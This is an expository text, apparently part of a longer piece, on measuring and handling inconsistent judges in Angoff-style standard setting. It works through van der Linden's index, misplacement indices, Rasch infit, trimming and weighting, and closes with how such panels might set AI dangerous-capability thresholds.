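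Because of this inconsistency, Judge D's standard depends on which items are on the test. Judge D's cut would correspond to an ability of −0.42 if the test had only items 2 and 4, and 0.57 if it had only items 1, 3 and 5. On the full test, examinees at these abilities would average 2.6 and 3.5 correct answers, respectively.

An analyst could convert every rating to an ability and see how widely the results scatter, but some ratings have no corresponding ability. A rating of 1.00 has none because these curves approach a success rate of 1.00 but never reach it. A rating of 0.20 also has none if even the weakest examinees answer the item correctly 25% of the time.

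### Van der Linden's method

The Dutch psychometrician Wim van der Linden developed a method that avoids this problem by starting from the judge's cut. Van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait method for determining inconsistencies*, describes inconsistency within a judge as a "hitherto ignored aspect of standard setting". A journal article on the method followed in 1982. The analysis has four steps:

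1. Fit an item response model to examinees' answers and set aside any items that do not fit it.
2. Add up the remaining items' curves to get the expected score at each ability, and find the ability at which this score equals the judge's cut.
3. Read off the height of each item's curve at that ability. This is the item's conditional probability, the success rate that the response data predict for examinees at that level.
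4. Find the absolute gap between each rating and its conditional probability, and average the gaps. Van der Linden calls this average E.

Judge D's cut of 3.10 corresponds to an ability of 0.10, which gives these results:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge D's rating | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Conditional probability | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
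| Gap | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Largest possible gap | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Judge D's ratings differ from the conditional probabilities by an average of ten percentage points, so E is 0.10. The last row shows how large each gap could have been. For item 5, the worst possible rating was 1.00, which is 0.68 away from the conditional probability of 0.32. The average of these largest gaps is M, and the index of consistency, C, compares E with it:

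C = 1 − E ÷ M = 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.69 = 0.86

The index is 1 if every rating matches its conditional probability and 0 if every rating is as far off as possible. Judges A, B and C score 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92. Judge B is by far the most lenient of the four but is about as consistent as Judges A and C, because the method compares Judge B's ratings with the success rates of a weaker examinee. A high index therefore doesn't show that a judge's cut is reasonable, since judges with cuts of 20% and 90% could both score 1.

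The gaps above and below the curves also cancel out, because step 2 sets the ability to the value at which the expected score equals the judge's cut. E is therefore not an error in the judge's cut for this test. It matters when the cut must apply to other items, or when someone wants to treat the judge's ratings as describing a real kind of examinee.

Values of C from different tests are hard to compare, because M depends on the conditional probabilities. An average gap of 0.14 gives a C of 0.77 if M is 0.6. If the borderline examinee has about a 90% chance of answering each item correctly, M is 0.9 and the same gap gives a C of 0.84.

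### Results from a physics test and two medical examinations

Van der Linden (1982), in *Assessing Inconsistencies in Standard Setting with the Angoff or Nedelsky Technique*, tried the method on a 25-item physics test that 156 tenth-grade pupils had taken. Eight judges used the Angoff method, and nine used Nedelsky's method of crossing out wrong options. Van der Linden found serious errors with both methods, and considerably larger ones with Nedelsky's, and suggests that judges often give a low probability to an easy item and a high one to a hard item.

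Some of the difference between the methods is unavoidable, because a Nedelsky judge has only four possible ratings for a four-option item. If the conditional probabilities were spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, a Nedelsky judge who always chose the nearest available rating would still have an average gap of about nine percentage points, compared with just over one point for an Angoff judge who rounded to the nearest 0.05.

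Only 18 of the 25 physics items fitted the Rasch model well enough for van der Linden to use them. The results therefore don't show how consistently the judges rated the other seven, more than a quarter of the test. The curves are also estimates. With 156 pupils, the observed success rate on an item has a standard error of up to four percentage points, so even a perfectly consistent judge's ratings would not match the estimated probabilities exactly.

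Four decades later, *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023) applied the same method to two 90-item tests for final-year medical students at the University of Nottingham. Eight clinical academics rated the items without seeing any performance data. The item response curves came from fitting the three-parameter model to 358 students' answers, and the model fitted all the items.

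| Judge | E, test 1 | C, test 1 | E, test 2 | C, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Tavakol and colleagues conclude that the judges were fairly consistent and that their errors were not serious and smaller than those van der Linden reported. They also give the largest possible gap for some of the items, and their values of C agree with the formula 1 − E ÷ M.

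The differences between the judges are small and not very stable across the two tests. If the judge numbers refer to the same people on both tests, Judge 4 was the least consistent both times, but Judge 8 went from the highest C on the first test to the joint second-lowest on the second. The correlation between the judges' two values is 0.11. A single value of C is therefore weak evidence that a judge is generally more or less consistent than a colleague.

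### Why a judge who rates every item the same scores well

We can use the invented test to work out whether a C of 0.78 is good. A cut of 3.00 corresponds to an ability of 0, at which the conditional probabilities for items 1 to 5 are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. All five judges below set that cut, so these probabilities apply to each of them.

| Judge's pattern | Ratings of items 1 to 5 | E | C | Correlation with conditional probabilities |
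|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right order, half the spread | 0.75, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Partly right order | 0.90, 0.90, 0.50, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| The same rating every time | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.76 | undefined |
| Reversed order | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.53 | −1 |

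A judge who writes 0.60 for every item, perhaps without reading them, scores 0.76. A judge who distinguishes most of the hard items from the easy ones but exaggerates some differences also scores 0.76. The judge who gets the order exactly backwards still scores 0.53. Someone who assigned the five correct values to the items at random would average 0.67.

The scores are this high because M is based on a judge whose every rating is as wrong as possible, such as 0 for an item that 90% of borderline examinees answer correctly. No judge who is trying to do the task comes close to that. It would be more useful to compare a judge's E with that of a constant judge, who gives every item the same rating. In the table, the judge with half the spread has half the constant judge's E, and the judge with the partly right order does no better than the constant judge.

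In a real example from the medical examinations, Tavakol and colleagues print 20 of Judge 8's ratings from the first test, on which this judge had the panel's highest C. For these 20 items, C is 0.77, but the correlation between the ratings and the conditional probabilities is only 0.01. If Judge 8 had rated all 20 items at 0.60, the average of the actual ratings, and kept the same overall cut, C would have been 0.84. For these items, at least, Judge 8's distinctions between easy and hard questions made the ratings less accurate.

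The 20 items are less than a quarter of the test and may not be typical of it. Across all 90 items, the panel's average ratings correlated with the conditional probabilities at 0.83, and at 0.84 on the second test. Either these 20 items were unusually difficult to judge, or averaging eight judges' ratings removed much of the individual error. In either case, the panel's correlation does not show how well any one judge can tell hard items from easy ones.

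Judge 8 also overestimated students on hard items and underestimated them on easy ones, which E does not show because it leaves out the direction of each gap. On the four of the 20 items with conditional probabilities below 0.50, Judge 8's ratings were 28 percentage points too high on average. On the two items with conditional probabilities above 0.90, they were about 17 points too low. Tavakol and colleagues cite earlier research by Impara and Plake that found the same tendency among judges. Plotting each gap against the item's conditional probability would make the pattern easy to see.

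Judge 8 rated one of the 20 items at 0.75, but the conditional probability for that judge was 0.36. Another judge rated the same item at 0.80, against a conditional probability of 0.31. When several judges' ratings are off in the same direction, the item may have a misleading option or a wrong answer key, or the topic may have been taught badly. Such an item counts against every judge in the calculation of C, even if the fault lies in the question.

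Judges differ greatly in how much they vary their ratings. Among the ten faculty members whom Kassab and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of a judge's ratings across the 120 items ranged from 8 percentage points to 27. If a judge's ratings and the conditional probabilities have the same average, the typical gap between them depends on three quantities:

typical gap = √(SD of ratings² + SD of conditional probabilities² − 2 × correlation × SD of ratings × SD of conditional probabilities)

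This is a root mean square, so it is usually somewhat larger than E. Suppose the conditional probabilities had a standard deviation of 20 points and two judges' ratings both correlated with them at 0.4. If the first judge's ratings had a standard deviation of 8 points and the second's had one of 27, their typical gaps would be 18 and 26 points. A judge who gave every item the same rating would have a typical gap of 20. The first two judges are equally good at telling hard items from easy ones, but the second would have a lower C than the judge whose ratings never varied.

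### Correlation with conditional probabilities

Correlating a judge's ratings with the conditional probabilities avoids this problem, since a correlation doesn't depend on how widely the judge spreads the ratings. Tavakol and colleagues report that Clauser, Clauser and Hambleton used this correlation in 2014 to measure a single judge's internal consistency. The calculation needs the same examinee data and fitted model as C.

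Without a model, an analyst can use the percentage of all examinees who answered each item correctly, as Kassab and colleagues did for their panel averages. This works less well if some items separate weak examinees from strong ones more sharply than others do. Two items that 70% of all examinees answer correctly can have quite different success rates among borderline examinees, who usually do worse on the item that discriminates more sharply (the one with the steeper curve).

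Correlation can miss errors in the spread of a judge's ratings. In the table above, the judge who uses only half the necessary spread has a perfect correlation, although the ratings of the easiest and hardest items are each 15 points off. The correlation is also undefined for the judge who always writes 0.60, and rounding can change it a lot when a judge varies the ratings by only a few points.

Reporting the correlation together with the spread of the ratings and of the conditional probabilities fills most of these gaps. A low correlation means the judge has the items in the wrong order, and a high correlation with a narrow spread of ratings means the judge understates the differences between items.

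### The misplacement index

The misplacement index is a simpler check that uses only the order of the items. Felianka Kaftandjieva devised it in 2006 for methods in which judges sort items into levels of competence instead of estimating probabilities. Kaftandjieva (2010) explains the index in *Methods for Setting Cut Scores in Criterion-referenced Achievement Tests*, using a 27-item English reading test for seventh-graders as an example. For each item, a judge stated the lowest level at which a learner could answer correctly, using the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2.

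The analyst compares each item with every item that the judge placed at another level. A comparison is misordered if the item at the higher level is actually the easier of the two. The index is:

misplacement index = 1 − misordered comparisons ÷ possible comparisons

The judge placed nine items at level A2, 12 at B1, four at B2 and two at C1. Each of the nine A2 items has 18 items at other levels to compare with, each B1 item has 15, each B2 item has 23 and each C1 item has 25. That makes 9 × 18 + 12 × 15 + 4 × 23 + 2 × 25 = 484 possible comparisons. The count includes every pair twice, once from each side, and so does the count of 146 misordered comparisons:

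1 − 146 ÷ 484 = 0.698

The judge ordered the two items correctly in almost 70% of the comparisons. In one of the mistakes, the judge placed the hardest item on the test, which only 16% of the students answered correctly, at B1, but placed an item that 56% answered correctly two levels higher, at C1. Kaftandjieva describes this judge as a leading European expert on linking tests to the framework, with many years of experience writing test items, and adds that most judges do worse.

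Common rank correlations cannot reach 1 when there are more items than levels, because items at the same level are tied. For a fictitious judge who sorted the 27 items perfectly, Spearman's coefficient was 0.93 and Kendall's was 0.83, but the misplacement index was 1. The index also gives a value for each item. For a judge who wrongly placed one item at C1, that item had the lowest value, 0.32, so organisers could begin a discussion with it.

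Kaftandjieva proposes accepting a judge's work if the index is above 0.5, which means most comparisons are correct, but prefers a minimum of 0.7 when the cut score will affect individuals. The expert's index of 0.698 is above the first minimum but just below the second.

The lower limit is too weak to be useful. A judge who sorted the items at random would score 0.5 on average, so about half of such judges would pass. The higher limit works better, but only on a reasonably long test. If each level has as many items as the expert assigned to it, a judge sorting at random would exceed 0.7 only about 1.5% of the time. With ten items split evenly between two levels, this would happen about 15% of the time.

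An analyst can also calculate the index for Angoff ratings by treating every distinct rating as a level. In the table of five judges, it would be 1 for the judge with half the spread, 0.88 for the judge with the partly right order and 0 for the judge with the reversed order. The index requires only the items' order of difficulty, which can come from the percentage of correct answers, without an item response model. But it does not show whether a judge's probabilities are too close together or too far apart, and putting two items of nearly equal difficulty in the wrong order counts as much as doing so with the easiest and hardest items.

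The index is undefined for a judge who puts all the items in one level, because there are no comparisons to make. Kaftandjieva considers this unimportant for the sorting methods, since such a judge's work cannot produce a cut score anyway. But it is a weakness for the Angoff method, because a judge who writes 0.60 for every item still contributes a cut score of 60% to the panel's average. The book's editors point out a smaller problem with items of exactly equal difficulty. A judge who places them at different levels can't have misordered them, but the formula still counts them as possible comparisons, which raises the index slightly.

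### Residuals for each answer option

None of these checks explains why a judge misjudged an item. The judge might, for example, have overlooked how tempting a particular wrong answer is. *Detecting Intrajudge Inconsistency in Standard Setting*, by van der Linden, Vos and Chang, describes a method that can locate such problems. For every item, judges estimate the probability that a borderline examinee would choose each option, including the wrong ones. The analysis then calculates residuals, which are the differences between these estimates and the probabilities that a perfectly consistent judge would have given.

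Suppose a judge expects 50% of borderline examinees to choose the right answer and 30%, 10% and 10% to choose each of the wrong ones. If the model predicts 50% for the right answer and 5%, 40% and 5% for the wrong ones, the judge's rating of the item matches the model exactly, so E would show no problem. But the residuals for the wrong options are +25, −30 and +5 percentage points, so the judge has misunderstood which mistake borderline examinees are most likely to make. The same judge's rating might be far off on a similar question without that tempting option.

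Large residuals can indicate that inconsistency comes from an answer option, a whole item or a judge. But on a 120-item test with four options per item, the method would require each judge to give 480 probabilities instead of 120, and the probabilities for each item would have to add up to 1. The analyst needs to know which option each examinee chose, not only whether the answer was right, and needs enough examinees to estimate how often borderline examinees choose the less popular options. The method doesn't apply to short-answer questions and practical tasks because they have no fixed options.

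Like C, the residuals compare each judge with an examinee at that judge's own standard, so they would not show whether the standard is too high or too low.

### Comparing a judge with the rest of the panel

All the checks so far need examinees' answers, which may not exist for a new test or for an AI evaluation whose threshold no model has yet approached. Many-facet Rasch analysis can work from the judges' ratings alone. It adds further influences on a score, called facets, to the Rasch model. *A short questionnaire to assess pediatric resident's competencies*, a study of how doctors rate trainees, gives the basic form of the model, in which the chance of a higher score rises with the trainee's ability and falls with the item's difficulty and the judge's severity. The analysis estimates each judge's severity and adjusts the trainees' results for it.

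For an Angoff panel, the main facets are the judges' severity and the items' difficulty as the panel sees it. Engelhard's *Evaluating Bookmark Judgments* describes a series of studies since 1997 that applied the approach to standard setting. A later study, *Using the Many-Faceted Rasch Model to Evaluate Standard Setting Judgments* (Kaliski, Wind and colleagues, 2012), analysed yes-or-no judgments from a panel for the Advanced Placement exam in environmental science, which American secondary-school students can take for college credit. Percentage ratings usually need to be grouped into ordered categories before this analysis.

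The model predicts each rating from the judge's severity and the item's judged difficulty. A statistic called infit then summarises how far a judge's actual ratings are from the predictions:

infit = sum of squared residuals ÷ sum of the squared residuals that the model expects

A value near 1 means the judge's ratings vary about as much as the model predicts. A much higher value means the judge often disagrees with the panel about which items are hard, even after allowing for severity.

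The interactions in the invented table illustrate the idea without a Rasch model. Their squares add up to 0.0710 across the panel, of which Judge D contributes 0.0380, or 54%. Judges B and C contribute 18% each and Judge A 10%. Judge D also had the lowest C, so here Judge D stands out both when judges are compared with the panel and when they are compared with examinees' answers.

A many-facet analysis and the index C can give different results for the same judge. The many-facet analysis estimates item difficulty from the panel's own ratings, so it does not count an error that all the judges share as inconsistency. If three judges overlook a misleading answer option and the fourth notices it, the fourth will have the largest residual. But if examinees' answers show that the item is hard, the fourth judge would do better on C.

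Unusually low infit can also be a warning sign. *Interrogating the Construct of PRETCO-Oral*, a study of people marking an oral English test, uses two common ranges of acceptable infit, 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.7 to 1.3, and explains that values below the range may come from markers who keep to the middle of the scale. But low infit does not reliably identify an Angoff judge who gives every item the same rating. If the rest of the panel sees large differences between the items, that judge's ratings will be too low on the easy items and too high on the hard ones, and the residuals can be large. The judge's infit may be high, low or normal. The standard deviation of the judge's ratings does identify the problem, because it is zero when all the ratings are the same.

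Infit limits based on a panel's own mean and standard deviation may not detect an inconsistent judge when the panel is small. In a study of five people scoring a management exercise, *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* recommends retraining or replacing anyone whose infit is more than two standard deviations above the mean. The five values ran from 0.88 to 1.16, all within the resulting range of 0.78 to 1.22. However, no value could have fallen outside that range, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation, and in a group of five nobody can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the group's own mean. A panel needs at least six judges before anyone can exceed this limit, and with six, the other five would need almost identical infit values.

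## Retraining, removing or reweighting inconsistent judges

When a judge's ratings are not consistent with a single borderline examinee, organisers can show the judge which ratings conflict and allow revisions. They can also excuse judges from items they don't understand, give some judges less weight or remove them from the panel. Reweighting and removing judges change whose opinions determine the cut score, so they need more justification.

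### Feedback between rounds

Feedback is the easiest remedy to defend, because the judges make every change themselves. Of the 34 standard-setting methods that Kaftandjieva reviewed, 14 require feedback on judges' own ratings. But few researchers had tested whether such feedback makes judges more consistent before Harrison (2015) reported a randomised experiment with 36 judges in *Non‐numeric Intrajudge Consistency Feedback in an Angoff Procedure*.

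Harrison's dissertation, *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure* (2013), gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. The judges had all taught in secondary or higher education, and they rated 50 vocabulary items in three rounds. After each of the first two rounds, 18 randomly chosen judges received feedback on how well their rating of each item fitted their other ratings, while the other 18 did a different task. The feedback contained no numbers, so judges could not copy the success rates predicted from the response data.

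The judges who received feedback became significantly more consistent than the others, and the effect was stronger after the first round than after the second. But the judges rated the same 50 items each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have rated new items more consistently. Harrison held 23 sessions for the 36 judges, fewer than two judges per session on average, so the result may not apply to a large panel that discusses its ratings.

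Harrison found no sign that feedback of this kind makes judges disagree more. The judges' cuts spread out more over the rounds in the group without feedback, while the judges with feedback came to disagree less about particular items. Feedback could in principle increase disagreement if two judges imagine different borderline examinees, since describing each examinee more faithfully may move their cuts further apart.

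Harrison reports that the unexplained share of the variance fell from 36% in the first round to 23% in the third, and that the standard error of the cut for a fixed set of items fell from 1.49 to 1.38. Harrison equates this to hiring two more judges. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges, so ten judges with the lower error are as precise as 10 × (1.49 ÷ 1.38)², or 11.7, judges with the higher one.

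Reducing the judge-by-item interaction alone would not always help this much. If feedback had reduced the medical school's interaction variance by a third, the standard error for its ten judges would have fallen only from 2.33 to 2.32 points. Feedback on consistency is more useful when the cut score must also apply to items the judges have not rated.

Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, found that the most important factor in how judges responded to feedback was whether they could answer the item. Judges who could answer it tended to trust their own sense of its difficulty, even when the data contradicted them. In the 2009 experiment with manipulated performance data, by contrast, judges changed their ratings to fit false figures. Closer agreement with the data after numerical feedback is therefore weak evidence that judges understand the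 items better.

### Consensus and consistency together

Organisers show judges each other's ratings more often than an analysis of their own. *Interjudge Consensus and Intrajudge Consistency* (1990) examined whether seeing other judges' ratings makes individual judges less consistent. Eleven judges from different regions of the United States rated 65 items from a national health certification examination, then received a list of everyone's ratings and discussed it. Every judge changed at least four ratings, and two changed 20 or more. Both agreement between judges and the consistency of individual judges improved.

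All 11 judges saw the list, so there was no comparison group, and some of the gain in consistency may have come from judges moving toward the panel's average. That average is often closer to an item's real difficulty than a single judge's rating, because individual errors partly cancel out. In the invented table, Judge D's ratings differed from the conditional probabilities by an average of 0.10. If Judge D moved every rating halfway to the panel's average, the gap would fall to 0.06, even if Judge D had learned nothing about borderline examinees.

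Judges can reach consensus and also be consistent, but consistency they gain by copying one another does not make the cut score more stable. Organisers who want to know how consistent their judges are should measure consistency before any discussion.

### Items the judges cannot answer

A judge can also be inconsistent because some items are outside their knowledge. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 items before rating them. The judges gave significantly lower ratings to the items they had answered incorrectly. *The Effect of Rating Unfamiliar Items on Angoff Passing Scores* found the same pattern for items that judges identified as unfamiliar.

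Suppose each of ten judges does not know 12 of the 120 items on a test and rates those items 20 percentage points too low. Every judge's cut is then two percentage points too low, and so is the panel's. If the judges have different gaps in their knowledge, no single item looks unusual. The bias does not increase the standard error either, because it is the same for every judge.

Removing judges would not solve this problem, since every judge has it. Organisers can instead have judges answer the items first, then exclude each judge's ratings of the items that judge got wrong. The version of the Angoff method in *Examination of the Application of Item Response Theory* can combine the remaining ratings because it places ratings of different items on a common scale.

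### Removing severe judges and removing inconsistent ones

Severity and inconsistency are different problems. In the invented table, Judge B is by far the most lenient, but Judge D is the least consistent. Removing Judge D would raise the cut only from 3.20 to 3.23, while removing Judge B would raise it to 3.40. Judge B may have set a low cut because of a coherent view of what a borderline examinee can do, and organisers who remove Judge B are choosing a stricter standard.

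The faculty panel that Kassab and colleagues studied shows how much the choice of which judges to remove can affect the cut score on a real examination. The ten judges' average ratings were 81.21, 68.62, 64.90, 63.11, 67.83, 63.96, 66.58, 59.23, 78.71 and 77.17, with a mean of 69.13. The table shows the results of removing different judges. Its last column accounts for the school's practice of lowering the cut score by one standard error of measurement.

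| Judges removed | Cut score | Standard error from the usual formula | Correct answers needed out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.13% | 2.33 points | 78 |
| The three most severe (1, 9 and 10) | 64.89% | 1.21 | 73 |
| The three most lenient (4, 6 and 8) | 72.15% | 2.51 | 82 |
| The four whose ratings vary least (6, 8, 9 and 10) | 68.71% | 2.63 | 78 |

Removing the three most severe judges lowers the pass mark by five items. If students' scores are spaced as closely just below the pass mark as just above it, about six of the 73 students would pass instead of failing. Removing the three most lenient judges would fail five students who had passed.

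The cut of 64.89% has the smallest standard error, 1.21 points, but there is no evidence that it is more reproducible. The usual formula assumes a random sample of judges, and these seven remain because their cuts are close together. A new panel of ten could again include severe judges, and organisers would have to remove them too.

Suppose the school always removed the three most severe of ten judges, and the cuts of all eligible judges followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.37 points. The school's cuts would then average 3.4 points lower than those of full panels. Their true standard error would be about 2.5 points, slightly more than the 2.33 for keeping everyone, but the usual formula would typically underestimate it at about 2.0.

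Removing the four judges whose ratings vary least barely moves the cut, and the pass mark stays at 78, because two of the four are severe and two are lenient. The standard error rises because fewer judges remain. These four judges' ratings had standard deviations of only 8 to 10 percentage points across the 120 items, so they may not have distinguished well between easy and hard questions.

A narrow spread of ratings is only weak evidence that a judge is inconsistent, because the judge may still have ranked the items correctly. Judge 4, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 27 points, may have exaggerated the differences between items. Kassab and colleagues do not report how each judge's ratings correlated with item difficulty, which would be a better basis for deciding whether to retrain, remove or reweight a judge.

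An inconsistent judge's errors can cancel out in the cut score for the rated items, so removing the judge is easier to justify if they misunderstood the task or if the cut score must apply to other items.

### Giving inconsistent judges less weight

Weighting is a milder alternative, because every judge still contributes to the cut:

weighted cut = sum of (weight × judge's cut) ÷ sum of weights

If the medical school had given the four judges with the narrowest spread half the weight of the others, the cut would have been 68.97%. Unequal weights also reduce precision, as if the panel had fewer judges:

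effective number of judges = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective number of judges here is 8² ÷ 7, or 9.1 instead of ten. The formula assumes that the judges' cuts vary equally around the average. Precision could improve if the consistent judges' cuts were also closer together, but a judge can be consistent and still disagree with the others.

The index of consistency C makes a poor weight. On the first Nottingham test that Tavakol and colleagues analysed, C ranged from 0.74 to 0.81, so the most consistent judge would get only 9% more weight than the least consistent. In the invented table, weighting by C leaves the cut at 3.20.

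Dividing by the square of each judge's average gap makes the weights differ more. Judge A would have almost six times Judge D's weight, and the cut would be 3.18. The four judges would count as only about three equally weighted ones. Such weights also magnify chance differences in consistency. Judge 8 at Nottingham would have had the largest weight on the first test and one of the smaller ones on the second, assuming the judge numbers refer to the same people.

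Researchers who combine expert estimates in other fields also continue to disagree over whether to weight experts equally or by performance, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. For an Angoff panel, equal weights are safer unless differences in consistency are large and recur on other items.

### The dispute over removing judges

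Kaftandjieva takes a substantial difference between a judge's ratings and the response data as a sign that the judge misunderstood the task and that the ratings cannot be trusted. Kaftandjieva prefers to find this out during training, when the judge can still change. If organisers discover it only when they calculate the cut score, Kaftandjieva recommends weighting judges by their consistency. Richard Jaeger suggested in 1991 that organisers analyse judges' recommendations afterwards to identify those with enough expertise. Kaftandjieva reads this as an indirect proposal to disqualify very inconsistent judges or give them less weight.

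Critics object that removing judges makes the panel less representative. This is a serious problem when the judges with gaps in their knowledge come from particular groups. *The Effect of Rating Unfamiliar Items on Angoff Passing Scores* notes that such gaps are especially likely when a panel includes parents, administrators or union representatives. A rule based on consistency could remove most of these judges and leave the decision to subject experts, who may want a different standard.

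Kaftandjieva acknowledges that some people consider removing judges "politically incorrect", but replies that fairness to examinees matters more than fairness to judges. Ronald Berk's proposal to consult two groups is one way to reconcile these aims. Subject experts who can estimate item difficulty would rate the items. Representatives of everyone with a stake in the test would explain their expectations beforehand and review the cut score afterwards. The process would then include the representatives' values without asking them to estimate probabilities for questions they may not understand.

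Removing judges after they have rated the items also allows organisers to influence the result. In the medical school's case, someone who knew the ten cuts could have set the pass mark at 73, 78 or 82 by choosing which judges to remove, and then found a reason for removing them. A defence of Jaeger's position is that credentials and experience do not reliably show who can do the task. Judges' ratings provide more direct evidence, which is available only after they have rated something.

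Kaftandjieva also compares removing a judge to excluding a juror whose personal characteristics might bias their judgment. But courts normally screen jurors before a trial, and dismissing one because of how they voted would discredit the verdict. The comparison therefore supports screening judges during training more than removing them once their cut scores are known.

A third objection is that checking ratings against examinees' answers pulls the standard towards current performance. If schools teach an essential topic badly, borderline examinees will do poorly on it. A judge who expects them to know it will look inconsistent, and removing that judge would build the effects of bad teaching into the standard.

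The checks based on conditional probabilities partly avoid this objection, because a judge who wants a cut of 90% can be perfectly consistent even if few current examinees reach it. But the checks take the order of difficulty from current examinees, so the objection still holds for individual items. Kaftandjieva calls the comparison with data "the only reality check we have at our disposal", and ignoring it would leave misunderstandings undetected. Organisers can reduce the risk by checking the items with the largest gaps for flaws before they blame the judge.

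Disagreeing with the rest of the panel is a weaker reason to remove a judge than disagreeing with examinees' answers. *A Standard Setting Exercise* describes a Rasch analysis of experts' pass-or-fail verdicts on people's writing. One expert's verdicts correlated negatively with the others', and one writer received a similarly irregular pattern of verdicts. The analysts removed both patterns and reported that "consensus appears". But removing whoever disagrees most will almost always increase agreement. The expert may have misunderstood the task or valued something that colleagues overlooked, and the verdicts alone are not enough to tell which.

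### Medians and trimmed means

Organisers can use the median or a trimmed mean to limit the influence of extreme judges without deciding whether anyone is at fault. Both treat severe and lenient judges alike, and organisers can choose one before the panel meets. The table compares the two methods for the medical school's ten judges.

| Method | Cut score | Correct answers needed out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
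| Mean | 69.13% | 78 |
| Trimmed mean, one judge from each end | 68.86% | 78 |
| Trimmed mean, two judges from each end | 68.18% | 77 |
| Median | 67.21% | 76 |

All three alternatives are lower than the mean because the three severe judges are further from the centre than the lenient ones. If Judge 1 had set a cut of 95 instead of 81.21, the mean would have risen by 1.4 points and the alternatives would have stayed the same.

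The median can be unstable when judges form separate groups. No judge on this panel set a cut between 69 and 77. If organisers had replaced Judges 5 and 7 with judges who set cuts of 79, the mean would have risen from 69.1 to 71.5 and the median from 67.2 to 72.9. With such a panel, finding out why the groups disagree is more useful than looking for a better average.

A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest judges' cuts is usually a better safeguard than the median. For ten judges whose cuts follow a normal distribution, its standard error is about 3% larger than the mean's, while the median's is about 18% larger. The usual figure of 25% for the median applies to large panels.

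The usual formula understates the error of a trimmed mean, just as it does after organisers remove severe judges. Applied to the eight remaining cuts, it gives 2.09 points. A better estimate keeps ten values but replaces each dropped cut with the nearest remaining one, and then calculates the standard deviation:

standard error ≈ standard deviation after replacement ÷ ((1 − share of judges dropped) × √(number of judges))

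For this panel, the estimated error of the trimmed mean is 6.44 ÷ (0.8 × √10), or about 2.5 points, slightly larger than the untrimmed mean's 2.33. Trimming has, however, made the cut less sensitive to a single extreme judge.

Neither trimming nor the median deals with inconsistency. A judge who rates every item 0.67 would be near the middle of this panel and would not be removed by any trimming. In the invented table, the median is the average of Judge A's and Judge D's cuts, so it gives Judge D, the least consistent judge, more influence than the mean does.

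### A defensible rule for removal

Organisers who may want to remove judges should set the rule for doing so before anyone rates the items. The rule should be based on the judges' consistency, not on their severity. An analyst should apply it before calculating the panel's cut score, so that nobody can choose which judges to remove by their effect on the pass rate.

For a test like the medical school's, the rule could be to exclude judges whose ratings correlate below 0.2 with the conditional probabilities. With 120 items, a judge who assigned ratings at random would reach 0.2 only about 1.4% of the time. But a judge whose ratings would correlate at 0.3 over a very large number of items would be mistakenly excluded about 12% of the time.

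The same limit would be far less reliable on a short test. A judge rating at random would reach it about one time in five with 20 items, and more than one time in three with the medical school's five practice questions. A short training exercise can reveal that a judge has misunderstood the instructions, but it cannot reliably show who can estimate difficulty. Organisers who want to screen judges during training need a much longer set of practice items with known difficulties.

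The organisers also need enough judges left after any exclusions. If the school had removed the four judges with the narrowest spread, it would have had six left, but its own data suggested it needed 11 to satisfy the half-SEM rule. Inviting a few extra judges is cheaper than convening another panel.

The report should give the cut with and without the excluded judges, the standard error of each, and the reason for each exclusion. For the medical school, the two cuts would have been 69.13% and 68.71%. Both require 78 correct answers, so excluding the judges would not have changed any student's result. When the two cuts lead to different results, the organisers should use the one they committed to in advance and report how many examinees the choice affects.

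## What a small AI threshold panel would need

AI developers often define their published thresholds for dangerous capabilities in words rather than as scores. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber attacks, for example, covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared such definitions from three developers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and concluded that companies set them ad hoc and with limited justification. A threshold panel would have to decide which evaluation score shows that a model meets such a definition.

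There is no settled procedure for setting AI thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) combined an expert survey with a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that several groups of stakeholders should set thresholds, but disagreed about how they should do it.

### Panels that have judged AI risks

A few expert panels have used AI models' test results to estimate risks, though not with Angoff ratings. The closest example is a two-hour online workshop described by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a cybercrime group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. They did this for each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, assuming that the task was the hardest the model could solve.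 The organisers told them that the group's chance of success without a model was 25%.

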